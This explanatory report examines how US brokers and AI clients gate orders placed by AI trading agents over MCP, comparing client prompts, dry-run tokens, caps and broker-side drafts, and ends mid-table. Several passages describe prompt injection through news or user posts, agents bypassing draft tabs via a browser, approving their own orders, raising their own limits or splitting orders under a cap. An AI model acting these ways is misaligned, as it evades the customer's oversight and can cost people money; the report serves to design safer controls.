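# Human confirmation gates for orders placed by AI agents: who should enforce approval, and what is known about approval fatigue

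## What is a confirmation gate, and where can it sit?

A confirmation gate is a step at which an order stops until a person approves it. Such gates have mattered to retail investors since January 2026, when TradeStation became the first broker in the United States to let customers connect AI agents to live accounts. An agent here is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a price, reading the cash balance and sending an order. Inskip counted seven brokers with an official connection for agents by early November (*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, 2026). One of them, Robinhood, has also built agents into its own app and plans to offer them to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). About 200,000 Robinhood customers have opened an account for an agent to trade in,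 according to company figures cited by Finder.

Brokers disagree about whether a person has to approve each order. Some hold every order until the customer approves it, some make approval a setting, and some ask for approval once for a whole strategy. To compare these arrangements, it helps to know who can stop an order and at what point before it reaches the market.

### The path of one order

Suppose a customer types "buy $1,000 of this company" into an AI client, the application the agent runs in, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor. One share costs $40, so the correct order is for 25 shares.

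The AI client connects to the broker over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The broker runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of fields to fill in. Under the standard's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client fetches the list, the model selects a tool, and the client sends the call to the server and returns the server's answer to the model. Everything the model does in the account therefore passes through the client first.

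The tool list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* shows what this looks like for a share purchase:

1. `search` turns the company's name into a ticker symbol.
2. `get_equity_quotes` returns the current price, `get_equity_tradability` shows whether the share can trade in fractions, and `get_portfolio` returns the account's buying power.
3. `review_equity_order` simulates the order and returns any warnings. Nothing goes to the market.
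4. `place_equity_order` places the order.
5. Robinhood checks the order. It accepts an agent's trades only in a separate account that the customer has opened for the purpose, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.
6. Robinhood routes the order and a market fills it. Online investors often assume that they have a direct connection to the market, but the order goes to the broker, which decides where to send it, as the US securities regulator explains in the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013).

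The first three steps only read data or run simulations. The fourth can spend money, so a gate has to stop the order either in the AI client, before the call is sent, or at the broker, before the broker forwards the order.

Now suppose the agent proposes 1,000 shares, worth $40,000, when the customer wanted $1,000 worth. Software can easily make this mistake. The order tool of another broker, Public.com, has one field for the number of shares and another for the dollar amount, and a caller may fill in only one of them, according to Glama's *place_order*. If a model writes 1000 in the share field instead of the dollar field, the order is valid but forty times too large. Assume also that the account holds enough cash, since otherwise the broker would reject the order.

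### Three enforcement points

An enforcement point is the system that would refuse an order if approval were missing. For the 1,000-share order, three systems on this path are candidates.

**The broker** can hold the order until the customer confirms it on the broker's own app or website, regardless of what the agent did or how the customer configured the AI client. Robinhood's in-house assistant works this way. Under its customer agreement, Robinhood presents a pre-filled order ticket, and no transaction goes through until the customer has reviewed the details and tapped the final confirmation button. By default, an outside agent can send Interactive Brokers only an order instruction, a draft that reaches the market only if the customer submits it.

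**The AI client** can hold the tool call and show the customer a prompt. Inskip found that customers using Claude can set each action on a connected brokerage account to run always, to require permission each time, or to be off limits. If the customer declines, the call never leaves the client, and the order for 1,000 shares never reaches the broker. But a broker without its own gate would accept the same call from a client that shows no prompt. The MCP specification does not close this gap, because it only recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the client. The broker may not monitor the client either. In the disclosures to *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or monitor third-party agents.

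**Nothing but the user's instruction.** The customer writes "always ask me before you trade" and relies on the agent to comply. It may well do so nearly every time, but if it loses the instruction in a long conversation or mistakes a later remark for consent, no software stops the order. Robinhood warns customers that if they tell the agent to act without asking, it can trade without confirmation. The company's launch statement in May said agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026). A preview that depends on the agent's judgement fails as a confirmation gate, because the agent that is supposed to stop for approval is also the one whose mistakes the approval should catch.

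An order can go through more than one gate. For example, a cautious customer might confirm it first in Claude and again at the broker. One company can also control more than one enforcement point. When a customer uses the agent inside Robinhood's own app, Robinhood controls the first two because it supplies both the AI client and the brokerage.

### Controls that resemble a gate

Brokers and software makers also list several protections besides confirmation. These are useful, and in particular cases some are more useful than a gate, but none makes an individual order wait for a person to approve it.

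A dry run, or preview, is a simulated submission that returns an order's cost and warnings without placing it. Robinhood's `review_equity_order` is one example. For the mistaken order, it would return a cost of about $40,000 and quite possibly no warning, since buying 1,000 shares with sufficient cash breaks no rule. The agent receives this result, so the dry run becomes part of a gate only if the client or the broker shows it to the customer and waits for approval. The broker tastytrade requires a dry run and issues a token that the agent must submit with the order. Inskip notes that tastytrade itself tells customers the token is not human approval, because the same agent obtains and redeems it.

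Hard limits are caps on money, quantity, product or account that software enforces without asking anyone. Whether a limit stops the mistaken order depends on where it is set. Webull's local server comes with caps of 1,000 shares and $10,000 per order. The order is exactly at the share cap but exceeds the dollar cap, so it fails. It would go through under tastytrade's default cap of $50,000 in buying power. Limits also don't catch an order of the right size for the wrong company.

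A notification tells the customer about a trade after the agent has placed it. Robinhood sends a push message for each trade, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The agent's cancellation tool works only on open orders, and a market order for a heavily traded share may fill before the customer has unlocked the phone. The customer can then only sell the surplus 975 shares at whatever price the market offers. If the share price has fallen by 1 per cent by then, that costs $390.

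Standing authority is permission that the customer gives once and that lets the agent place later orders without further approval. For example, one sample request in Robinhood's overview is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2 per cent or more in a day. The customer may have read this rule carefully before approving it, but the approval covers the rule as the customer understood it. If the agent misreads $100 as 100 shares, it will repeat the error every time the rule triggers an order.

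All of these can be present without a confirmation gate. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a third-party system in which a model proposes orders from a snapshot of the customer's real account. The software caps each order at $25 by default and runs it through Robinhood's review tool. It submits the order only if someone has enabled live trading for that agent and switched on execution for the whole server. The $25 cap would reduce the mistaken order to less than one share, which is excellent protection, but once both switches are on, no person sees an order before the software submits it.

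### What a gate should catch

The person at a confirmation gate usually relies on an order ticket to decide whether to approve the order. Robinhood's agreement for its assistant mentions price, quantity, order type and fees, and a ticket also has to identify the security and whether the order is to buy or sell. Only some errors are visible in these fields.

| Error | Example | Can a person see it on the ticket? |
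|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The customer wanted to sell and the agent drafts a purchase | Yes, by comparing the ticket with the request |
| Wrong size or symbol | 1,000 shares in place of 25 | Yes, though a wrong symbol only if the customer knows the right one |
| Stale data | The agent relies on an old balance or an outdated news report | Rarely, unless it distorts the size or price |
| Prompt injection | Text on a web page leads the agent to buy a share nobody asked for | Only if the customer had a particular order in mind |
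| Bad idea, correctly executed | The order matches the plan and the plan rests on a mistake | No |

The strongest case for a gate is an order of the wrong size. At least one real error of this kind was expensive, although it involved a crypto wallet rather than a broker. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes an agent that had its own wallet and often sent small gifts of a token to strangers. After a crash, the agent restarted without its record of what the wallet already held. It bought about $300 worth of the token, checked the balance afterwards, treated all 52 million tokens in the wallet as the new purchase, and sent them all, worth roughly $450,000. The developer first suspected prompt injection but found none. A ticket would not have shown the missing data that caused the error, but anyone who read it would have seen the absurd quantity.

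Stale data is harder to catch when it doesn't produce an absurd number, because the ticket shows what the agent wants to buy but not the report or balance that led to the order. An approval can also become outdated. The SEC's *Executing an Order* cautions that by the time an order reaches the market, the price may be slightly or very different from the one on the screen, so a customer who approves a purchase at $40 may not get that price. A limit order addresses this price risk by setting the worst price the customer will accept.

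Prompt injection is text in a page or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. If it changes the order, a customer who asked for $1,000 of one company's stock has a fair chance of noticing another company's ticker. But customers cannot check every request this way. Another sample request in Robinhood's overview has the agent read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. This exposes the agent to a great deal of outside text. The customer also expects unfamiliar names on the tickets, so an order planted by an attacker would look much like the rest.

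Reviewing an order ticket doesn't help the customer catch a bad idea that the agent has carried out correctly. While testing Claude with Interactive Brokers, Inskip asked for an options trade that would pay off if USO, an oil fund, rose to $140 within two weeks. Claude proposed a spread, which meant buying the right to purchase at $130 and selling someone else the right to purchase at $140. Spreads with expiry dates a week apart cost almost the same, $2.77 and $2.79, and Claude chose the later date partly because it offered an extra week at no extra cost. But the extra week is a drawback at the target price, because the option the customer has sold still carries value while it has time to run. If USO reached $140 the day before the first expiry, the earlier spread would be worth about $8.30 and the later one about $6.30. The draft reached the broker as a valid order because the mistake was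 in the reasoning behind it. To catch the mistake, the customer would have had to redo the analysis, and people who can do that quickly have less need of the agent.

A visible error on the ticket can still be approved if nobody reads the ticket properly, and research on human checking gives two main reasons why this happens. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they receive more approval requests. A customer who has confirmed forty correct orders may approve the forty-first, the one for 1,000 shares, without checking the quantity. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's proposal without checking it enough, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. It can affect even the first ticket, which a customer may approve because the agent's explanation was fluent and the dry run returned no warning.

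## How do brokers gate agent orders today?

Of the seven US brokers Inskip tested, only TradeStation requires a person to confirm every order from an agent. At Interactive Brokers, Webull, Robinhood and Moomoo, whether a person must confirm an order depends on the product, connection or setting the customer uses. tastytrade and Public.com never require a person to confirm an individual order.

These terms go out of date within weeks. All seven brokers changed what they offer between 31 July and 2 November 2026, when Inskip last checked them. Three publish their rules in some detail: Interactive Brokers in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, Webull in the guide to its hosted server, and Public in its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*. For the other four, Inskip's tests are the best evidence. Two brokers outside her comparison appear in trade-press reports from June: Capital.com in *Japan's Robinhood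 Joins the MCP Craze* (Adoni, 2026) and IG Australia in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026). Those two entries are the most likely to have changed since.

| Broker and route | What must happen before an agent's order reaches the market | Does a person approve each order? | Latest evidence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard integration | The customer opens the agent's draft and submits it | Yes | 30 November, Interactive Brokers |
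| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | The customer qualifies once and funds a partition; the agent then submits orders | No | 30 November, Interactive Brokers |
| Webull, hosted server | The customer confirms the order in Webull | Yes | 2 November, Inskip; Webull |
| Webull, local tools | The agent submits an order within the customer's limits | No | 2 November, Inskip |
| TradeStation | The customer explicitly confirms the order | Yes | 2 November, Inskip |
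| Capital.com | Someone or something completes a two-step confirmation | Unclear | 9 June, Adoni |
| Moomoo | The agent submits the order, unless the customer has chosen to approve orders | Optional | 2 November, Inskip |
| Robinhood, outside agents | The agent submits the order in its separate account, unless the customer has switched approvals on | Optional | 2 November, Inskip |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | The customer confirms a strategy once | No | 2 November, Inskip; Public |
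| Public, MCP server | The agent submits the order | No | 2 November, Inskip |
| tastytrade | The agent completes a dry run of the same order | No | 2 November, Inskip |
| IG Australia | Nothing can: the agent has read-only access | Not applicable | 1 June, Chmiel |

### Orders that wait at the broker

Interactive Brokers (2026) opened its accounts to Claude on 1 June with the promise that "The Client Approves Every Trade." The agent's order instructions wait in an AI Instructions tab on the broker's own platforms, where the customer can submit, edit or discard them. Interactive Brokers' *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* calls this a "human-in-the-middle" approach. A customer who notices an order for 1,000 shares instead of 25 can correct the number in the order ticket without going back to the agent.

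The draft in Inskip's test was set to expire after seven days. That suits someone who checks the account only at weekends, but the reason for the order may no longer hold by the time they approve it. For example, an agent might propose a purchase on Monday because of a price fall that has reversed by Friday. A limit price does not stop the customer from buying for an outdated reason.

An agent that operates the customer's web browser may also be able to bypass the tab. Once the customer has logged in, it could presumably open the tab and press the submit button itself. In its disclosures, Interactive Brokers warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives the provider full control of the account. This warning is hard to reconcile with the standard integration, where the agent can only write drafts, but it does fit a browser agent.

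Webull lets AI agents create order instructions through its hosted server but gives them no tool for confirming those instructions. The customer must confirm each one in Webull's app or desktop program. Customers can connect to the server from Claude, ChatGPT or another client. Its seven tools for creating orders cover stocks, single options, option strategies, futures, crypto, event contracts and algorithmic orders. An agent can also list the instructions still awaiting confirmation and revoke one.

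The gate applies only to the hosted server, not to the whole account. Webull also supplies a server that customers run on their own computers, a set of agent skills and a command-line program, all of which still let an agent place orders itself. The difference has mattered more since 26 October, when both servers gained tools for reading news and posts by other Webull users, according to Webull's *Change Logs* (2026). Any of those posts could contain a prompt injection. The hosted server would hold the resulting order as a draft, but the local server could send it to the market if the customer had switched from test mode to live trading and the order was within the server's default caps. A customer can reduce this risk by restricting the agent to a list of chosen symbols.

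TradeStation publishes less about how its confirmation works. Inskip found that no order reaches the market until the customer approves it, but she considers Interactive Brokers stricter because it keeps submission out of the AI session. This suggests that TradeStation's customers confirm orders inside the chat. If so, the gate depends partly on the AI client presenting the request accurately, which may be one reason TradeStation accepts only Claude and ChatGPT.

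Adoni reported in June that Capital.com requires a two-step confirmation before an agent can execute a trade. The number of steps matters less than who completes them. An order at tastytrade also takes two steps, a dry run and a submission, and the agent can do both. It is unclear from Adoni's report whether a person has to act at either step at Capital.com, so it would be premature to count Capital.com among the brokers with a confirmation gate.

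### Approval as a setting, or once for a strategy

Moomoo lets the customer choose between automatic execution and approval before each order. It has no separate account for agents, so a customer who chooses automatic execution exposes the main account to the agent's mistakes. Moomoo's agent skills, an alternative to its hosted server, have stronger safeguards. They start in simulated trading and prompt the customer for a trading password before placing a live order. The password prompt works as a gate as long as the customer hasn't stored the password somewhere the agent can read it.

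Robinhood has an approval setting that is off by default for outside agents. When the customer turns it on, it works much like the drafts at Interactive Brokers. The agent proposes a trade, and the customer places it in the Robinhood app. Robinhood was still rolling out the setting in early November. The company says certain trades may need approval even when the setting is off.

In its Agentic Brokerage product, Public has the customer approve a strategy rather than each order. The customer describes the strategy in ordinary language. The AI asks for missing details, then translates the description into one or more confirmation screens, which the customer must review and confirm. Public then carries out the resulting transactions, which can include money transfers as well as trades, whenever their conditions are met. Under its agreement, Public will not alert the customer before a transaction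 or wait for confirmation. The arrangement runs until the customer or Public pauses or ends it, and neither can reverse a completed transaction.

The confirmation screens offer some protection against a misread instruction because they show the customer the AI's translation, not just the original request. If the AI has turned $100 into 100 shares, the customer can catch the mistake before activating the rule. After that, the next good chance to catch it is when someone reads the account history.

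Some strategies also leave the customer with little to check in advance. Public allows the scope, nature or occurrence of a transaction to depend on outside data. A rule to buy the top five companies in a ranking each month might look sensible on the confirmation screen, but the screen cannot show which companies those will be in March. The customer has approved only a method of choosing orders, so errors in the data feed would carry through to the orders themselves.

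Public also runs an MCP server that lets outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT price an order in advance and then place it. The customer has no strategy to approve first. In October Public began letting customers open a dedicated account for this kind of trading, but it doesn't require one.

IG Australia avoids the need to gate agent orders by giving the agent read-only access. When it connected its platform to ChatGPT in late May, the AI could see positions and market sentiment but could not execute trades, according to Chmiel. Charles Schwab may be taking the same approach. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders connect one AI model that cannot move client funds. That restriction may not rule out trading, but Inskip reports that Schwab's chief executive spoke only of checking balances and doing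 research. With read-only access, the customer enters every order by hand, so no order is placed unseen, but the customer can still act on the agent's bad idea.

### Movement in both directions

Between mid-September and late October, Webull added a confirmation step and Interactive Brokers created a way to skip one.

Webull documented its order instructions on 16 September and added a tutorial on placing orders on 22 September. Inskip dates the confirmation requirement to 29 September. It is less clear whether agents could previously place orders through the hosted server without confirmation. Inskip writes that the local tools "still" let an agent place orders itself, which implies that the hosted server once did too. But Webull lists the new tools as additions, and its log since mid-July doesn't record the removal of any tool that placed orders without confirmation. The hosted server may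 have gone from no trading to trading with confirmation.

Robinhood now lets customers insist on approving every trade that an agent makes. At the launch in May, it offered this setting for purchases that an agent made with a Robinhood credit card, but for trades it offered previews and no equivalent setting (Robinhood, 2026).

On 21 October, less than five months after promising that the customer approves every trade, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading. This lets an agent watch the market and submit orders under criteria the customer has set, without approval for each order. One of the company's sample requests is to close any stock position that falls 15 per cent below its purchase price.

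The agent can do this only inside an AI Partition, a compartment under the customer's main account. The customer funds it by transferring cash, within the broker's limits, and cannot move existing holdings into it. The agent may trade eligible stocks and equity options, using orders that expire at the end of the day. It cannot borrow, sell short, or trade penny stocks or fractional shares. The broker also slows the rate at which the agent submits orders.

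Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into the partition and the agent again tries to buy 1,000 shares at $40. The order fails because the partition doesn't hold $40,000. A $4,000 order for 100 shares would go through, even if the customer had wanted only 25. The partition limits how much the agent can lose, but nobody checks its orders below that limit. Stopping the agent also takes two steps, because revoking its access doesn't automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders.

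These changes have made Interactive Brokers and Robinhood more alike than they were in June. Each now has a mode in which the customer approves orders and a mode in which the agent trades alone with money set aside for it. An outside agent starts in the second mode at Robinhood, while at Interactive Brokers the customer has to qualify for that mode.

It is hard to say how many people these choices affect. The only survey figures come from eToro, a broker with AI products, and Adoni reports them without details of the sample. In that survey, 19 per cent of individual investors used AI applications to pick assets or adjust a portfolio, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. A separate figure, 39 per cent, measures willingness to adopt such tools. Most of the reported use could be people asking a chatbot about a stock, with no agent able to access their account. Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent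 accounts are a more direct measure, equal to about 0.7 per cent of its customers if each account belongs to a different person. Neither the survey figures nor Robinhood's total separates customers who approve each order from those who don't.

Brokers are adding connections for AI agents faster than these numbers reflect. In Japan, the investing app Woodstock lets agents place buy and sell orders, but Adoni could not establish what restrictions apply. In Germany, Scalable Capital lets customers trade and set up savings plans through Claude and ChatGPT (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*).

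### Who can use Autonomous Trading?

Interactive Brokers serves customers through different companies in different countries, and its statements about where Autonomous Trading is available are not fully consistent. It announced in October that eligible clients can authorise an agent, but its FAQ still described the feature as "planned" at the end of November. The FAQ had also changed since the October edition of the broker's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*.

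| Customers of Interactive Brokers in | Status on 27 October | Status on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Planned | Planned |
| Australia | Planned | Planned |
| Singapore | Planned | Planned |
| Ireland | Not listed | Planned |
| United Kingdom | Planned | Not open to new sign-ups |
| India and Japan | No AI integration of any kind | No AI integration of any kind |

The clearest case is the UK edition of Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, which offers the standard integration and states that "Instructions never become orders automatically." The reference to new sign-ups leaves it unclear whether some British customers joined before sign-ups closed.

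Elsewhere the feature is probably live for at least some customers, and "planned" may be left over from an earlier draft. The Irish edition of Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* gives working instructions for enrolment, including a prompt customers can paste into their AI client to set up the connection. The evidence is weaker for American customers, and Inskip advises them to check that the option appears in their account before relying on it.

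Besides meeting the location requirement, the customer needs an individual account without margin and then has to qualify. The account requirement rules out joint, retirement and adviser-managed accounts.

### What can ten approved trades show?

When Autonomous Trading launched, customers qualified for it by completing at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, each drafted by the agent and approved by the customer. Ten trades are very little evidence of the agent's reliability.

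Suppose the agent gets each order wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the customer notices every mistake. The chance of ten correct orders in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the error rates that ten clean trades would rule out with 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So ten clean trades rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent. An agent that gets one order in ten wrong would still produce ten clean trades about 35 per cent of the time, and one that gets one in twenty wrong would do so about 60 per cent of the time. If the second agent then placed one order every trading day, it would make roughly one mistake a month. To rule out an error rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, a customer would need 59 clean trades, and to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, 299.

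The trial shows even less in practice, because both assumptions are generous. If the customer notices only half of the errors, ten trades that look clean rule out only error rates above about 52 per cent. The trades are also unlikely to be independent. A customer who has the agent buy the same index fund ten times has mostly tested one request, and has learned little about how the agent handles an option or a stock split. Autonomous use is also a different and harder task, because the agent must decide on its own when a rule applies instead of drafting an order in answer to a request.

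The rule counts the trades that the customer submitted and sets no limit on the drafts that the customer rejected or corrected. A customer who rejects ten bad drafts and submits ten good ones therefore still qualifies, even though half of the agent's drafts were bad. The published requirements also don't tie the result to a particular model, so a customer could complete the trades with one AI model and then give the partition to another.

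The rule makes more sense as training for the customer. After ten approvals, a person has seen how the agent interprets ordinary requests, knows where drafts appear and has probably corrected one or two. Inskip calls the requirement a built-in trial run, and trades of around $100 keep any losses small. The two weeks may also give an impulsive customer time to reconsider, although the wording does not make clear whether the ten trades must be spread across that period or could all happen in one afternoon. However, ten uneventful approvals could also persuade a customer that the agent needs no watching, even though they are not enough evidence for that.

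Interactive Brokers has since relaxed the rule. By 30 November its published requirements no longer included the $100 minimum, so ten purchases of a single cheap share would meet them as written. The Irish site relaxes the rule further by letting customers take a twelve-question knowledge check instead of making the ten trades. The quiz can test whether a customer understands the risks, but it provides no evidence about the agent. The broker's willingness to accept it instead suggests that the trades were never meant to test the agent's accuracy. A customer who passes the quiz can let an agent trade alone without having reviewed any of its drafts.

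## What can the AI client and the broker each enforce?

The AI client and the broker can each stop an order, but only the client has a record of whether the customer pressed "allow". The broker receives only the order and its credentials, which look the same whether or not anyone approved. A broker that wants to be sure of the customer's approval has to collect it outside the client.

### Permission prompts in the AI client

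Clients usually set permissions separately for each tool. According to Anthropic, when a customer connects Claude to a service by entering its address, every tool starts at "Ask each time". The customer can change the setting for a single tool or skip approvals for the whole connection. With Robinhood's tools, for example, a careful customer might let `get_portfolio` run without approval and leave `place_equity_order` on "Ask each time".

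The customer can also remove the prompt later, perhaps on a busy day when it has become annoying. On Anthropic's business plans, the account owner can prevent this by setting a tool to "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for all staff, and individual users cannot override that setting. A private investor has no separate account owner to impose this restriction.

ChatGPT offers broader levels, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes as ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". At a level in between, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail. OpenAI lists purchases and other financial transactions among the actions that may need more review. The approval prompt can also include an "Always allow" button, which turns a single approval into a standing one. OpenAI withholds that button for actions that require additional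 safety review, but it doesn't say whether a share order is one of them.

In Cursor, a programming tool that can also connect to brokers, an order may be reviewed only by an AI model. In Auto-review mode, which has been the default since at least June, an AI classifier examines tool calls first. Customers can write instructions that steer the classifier towards blocking certain calls, and a blocked call produces an approval prompt, according to Cursor's *permissions.json reference*. Cursor's documentation describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail and not a hard security boundary, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

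A permission also belongs to a particular program, not to the brokerage account. Hartherz (2026) warns in *Claude*, a developer's guide to these settings, that they apply on Claude's website and in its desktop app, but that Claude Code in the terminal ignores them. Hartherz adds that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in Auto Mode. A customer who has set the order tool to "ask" in one program may therefore get no prompt from that setting in another.

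### Labels for read-only and destructive tools

A client can decide which calls need a prompt by using labels that the server attaches to its tools. The label `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as a price lookup. The label `destructiveHint` marks a tool that may overwrite or remove something rather than only add to it. If a tool has no labels, the standard's default is that it can change things and may be destructive.

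Clients can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. In ChatGPT's developer mode, for example, any tool without the read-only label counts as a write action and needs confirmation, according to *ChatGPT Developer Mode*. According to NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures*, the futures broker's server, which was still being tested with simulated money in July, has seven tools that change something. NinjaTrader marks six of them as destructive, including those for placing and cancelling orders, and warns that a client may run the seventh, which creates price alerts, without asking.

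Whoever writes a server also writes its labels, so a dishonest developer could label an order tool as read-only. The current specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This problem is smaller with a broker's official server, since the customer already trusts the broker with money, than with a server published by a stranger.

Even an accurate label describes a tool, not an individual order, so `place_equity_order` has the same label whether the agent is buying $10 or $40,000 of shares. A client that relies on the label alone has to request approval for both orders or for neither. The label also doesn't reflect what else the agent can reach, although an order tool is more dangerous in a session where the agent also reads strangers' posts. In a March post on the labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) advised developers to use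 them for the interface and to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls".

### Why a broker cannot tell whether the client asked

The MCP specification makes its rule about untrusted labels mandatory (MUST). It only recommends (SHOULD) keeping a human in the loop, prompting for confirmation on sensitive operations, and showing the customer the details of a call before sending it, so a client can skip all three and still comply.

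A stricter rule would not let the broker confirm that the customer approved an order, because the broker sees only the call. Under the version of the standard released in July, each request carries the client's name, version and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the client fills in all of these itself. The call has no standard field for the customer's approval, and the client would fill that in too if it existed.

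A server can do better by asking its own question. The standard calls this elicitation, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The agent calls the order tool.
2. Instead of placing the order, the server returns a question, such as "Buy 1,000 shares for about $40,000?"
3. The client shows the question to the customer.
4. The client repeats the call with the answer attached: accept, decline or cancel.

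This is an improvement because the broker can include the total cost in the question and hold the order until an answer arrives. But the answer still comes through the client, and the server cannot distinguish a customer's considered approval from an "accept" returned by a client that never showed the question. Claude and ChatGPT are unlikely to do this because their makers would have a great deal to lose, but a broker that accepts any client can be less sure that the customer saw the question.

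### tastytrade's confirmation token

tastytrade's dry-run token is the most carefully built check of this kind. The agent gets it by simulating an order and must submit it with the real one, and tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes how the server matches the two.

The server ties the token to a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the order. Changing 25 shares to 1,000 produces a different fingerprint. If h is the hash function, a token issued for order x at time t₀ works for a later order y at time t only when

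h(y) = h(x), t − t₀ ≤ 60 seconds, and nobody has used the token before.

The hash also covers the address that receives the order, so a token from one endpoint doesn't work at another. The token protects against an agent that previews one order and sends a different one; in tastytrade's words, "you cannot dry-run one share and submit a thousand." It also ensures that the preview is less than a minute old.

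None of these conditions involves a person. An agent that has misread $1,000 as 1,000 shares will preview an order for 1,000 shares, receive a valid token for it and submit it, possibly before the customer notices.

tastytrade's own statements about this are inconsistent. Its announcement of the connection promised that "the account owner must confirm every trade". The same announcement explains that the client will ask for permission the first time it uses each tool, and that the customer can "approve it once or allow it going forward", as tastytrade put it. The server's disclosures go further and allow for "an automated system you build and operate yourself". The disclosures fit the mechanism better. A customer confirms every trade only if the client's prompt stays switched on.

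The token's time limit keeps the preview fresh, but it can also penalise customers who check most carefully before answering the approval prompt. Suppose Claude holds the final call until the customer presses "allow", and the customer first spends three minutes researching the company. By then the token has expired, so the agent has to run the preview again and Claude has to ask again.

### Kraken's acknowledgement

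Kraken, a crypto exchange, has moved from a check that the agent could complete alone towards one that involves the customer. In July, its server rejected calls to place orders, withdraw funds or make transfers unless they included the field `acknowledged: true`. Kraken's *MCP server* described this as a confirmation gate that did not rely "on the agent's judgment alone". But the agent supplied the field itself, so it could still place a mistaken order by including it.

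By November, the server was requesting the customer's approval through elicitation on every such call and proceeding only if they gave it. This works as a gate only if the client can display the request. If it can't, the server accepts the agent's own `acknowledged: true`, as it did before, so the call can proceed without a person's approval. Kraken tells customers with such a client to rely on the client's own approval prompt.

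Starting the server with the flag `--allow-dangerous` turns the gate off. However, Kraken's default set of tools includes simulated trading but no live orders, so a customer has to add the live trading tools and supply a key that permits them before an agent can place a real order.

### Approval outside the client

The broker can verify approval only if it arrives by a route that neither the agent nor the client controls. Draft orders at Interactive Brokers and on Webull's hosted server work this way because the agent's connection cannot submit them. Neither an "always allow" setting in the client nor a prompt injection changes this.

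Crypto wallets use the same design. Base's *Approval Mode* describes a server for agents on the Base blockchain. Whenever an agent tries to send or swap tokens, the server returns a link and a request number. The customer opens the link and approves the transaction in their own Base account, and the agent uses the number to check whether the customer has approved it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard has a general version of this, in which the server sends the customer to a web page outside the client. The client's "accept" means only that the customer agreed to open the page, so the server has to check its own records to find out whether they completed the steps there. MCP requires this method for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets that authorise transactions. A plain yes or no to an order is not a secret, so a broker can also ask for it inside the client without breaking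 the standard.

A separate record of approvals is not enough if the agent can write to it. *Provider Approval UX* documents a third-party gateway that connects agents to Interactive Brokers. The document describes client prompts as "not a security boundary", and the gateway refuses any order without a stored approval that matches a current preview. This is stricter than relying on the client, but the gateway creates the approval through another MCP tool, which any caller with the right permission can use. If the customer gives the agent that permission, the agent can approve its own orders.

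European law already requires this kind of approval for many online payments. Under the dynamic linking rule in Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's authentication then produces a code specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. If malware changes a €100 payment to €1,000 after the payer has approved it, the code no longer works.

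Dynamic linking combines what tastytrade and Interactive Brokers do separately. It ties the code to the transaction details, as tastytrade's hash does. It also requires a person to authenticate before the code is issued, whereas tastytrade's agent can get a token by calling another tool. The rule covers payments, not share orders, so it does not require brokers to do this for an agent's trades. An equivalent for shares would have to cover the security, direction, quantity and, for a limit order, price. A market order would be harder to cover in full because nobody knows the final amount when the customer approves it.

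### Hard limits

How much protection a hard limit gives depends on what it measures and who can change it.

Webull's $10,000 cap limits the value of an order. tastytrade's $50,000 cap limits the order's effect on buying power, although the setting's name suggests that it limits order value. For shares bought with cash, the two amounts are about the same. If the customer borrows and the broker requires half the price up front, a $90,000 purchase uses $45,000 of buying power and stays within the cap.

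A per-order cap also doesn't limit repeated orders. The MCP specification encourages clients to pass a server's error messages back to the model so that it can correct mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format, and try again. An agent still trying to buy 1,000 shares at $40 could therefore respond to Webull's cap by sending five orders for 200 shares, each worth $8,000. NinjaTrader's server addresses this by capping the agent's total exposure and its volume per session, with limits the customer sets when approving the connection.

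Webull says its caps sit in a settings file on the customer's computer. A programming agent with permission to edit files there could raise them. NinjaTrader gives the agent a tool that updates the account's risk settings, although it marks the tool as destructive so that most clients can ask the user first. Kraken recommends setting limits on position size and tradable pairs on its own website, where they attach to the key that the agent uses. That is a better place for them because the limits then apply whichever program holds the key.

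### Which layer stops which error?

The table assumes that the client asks the customer to approve every order and that the customer reads what the client shows. "Cap" means a limit on the value of each order.

| Error | Client prompt | Dry-run token | Cap | Draft at the broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase instead of a sale | Customer can stop it | Passes | Passes if small enough | Customer can stop it |
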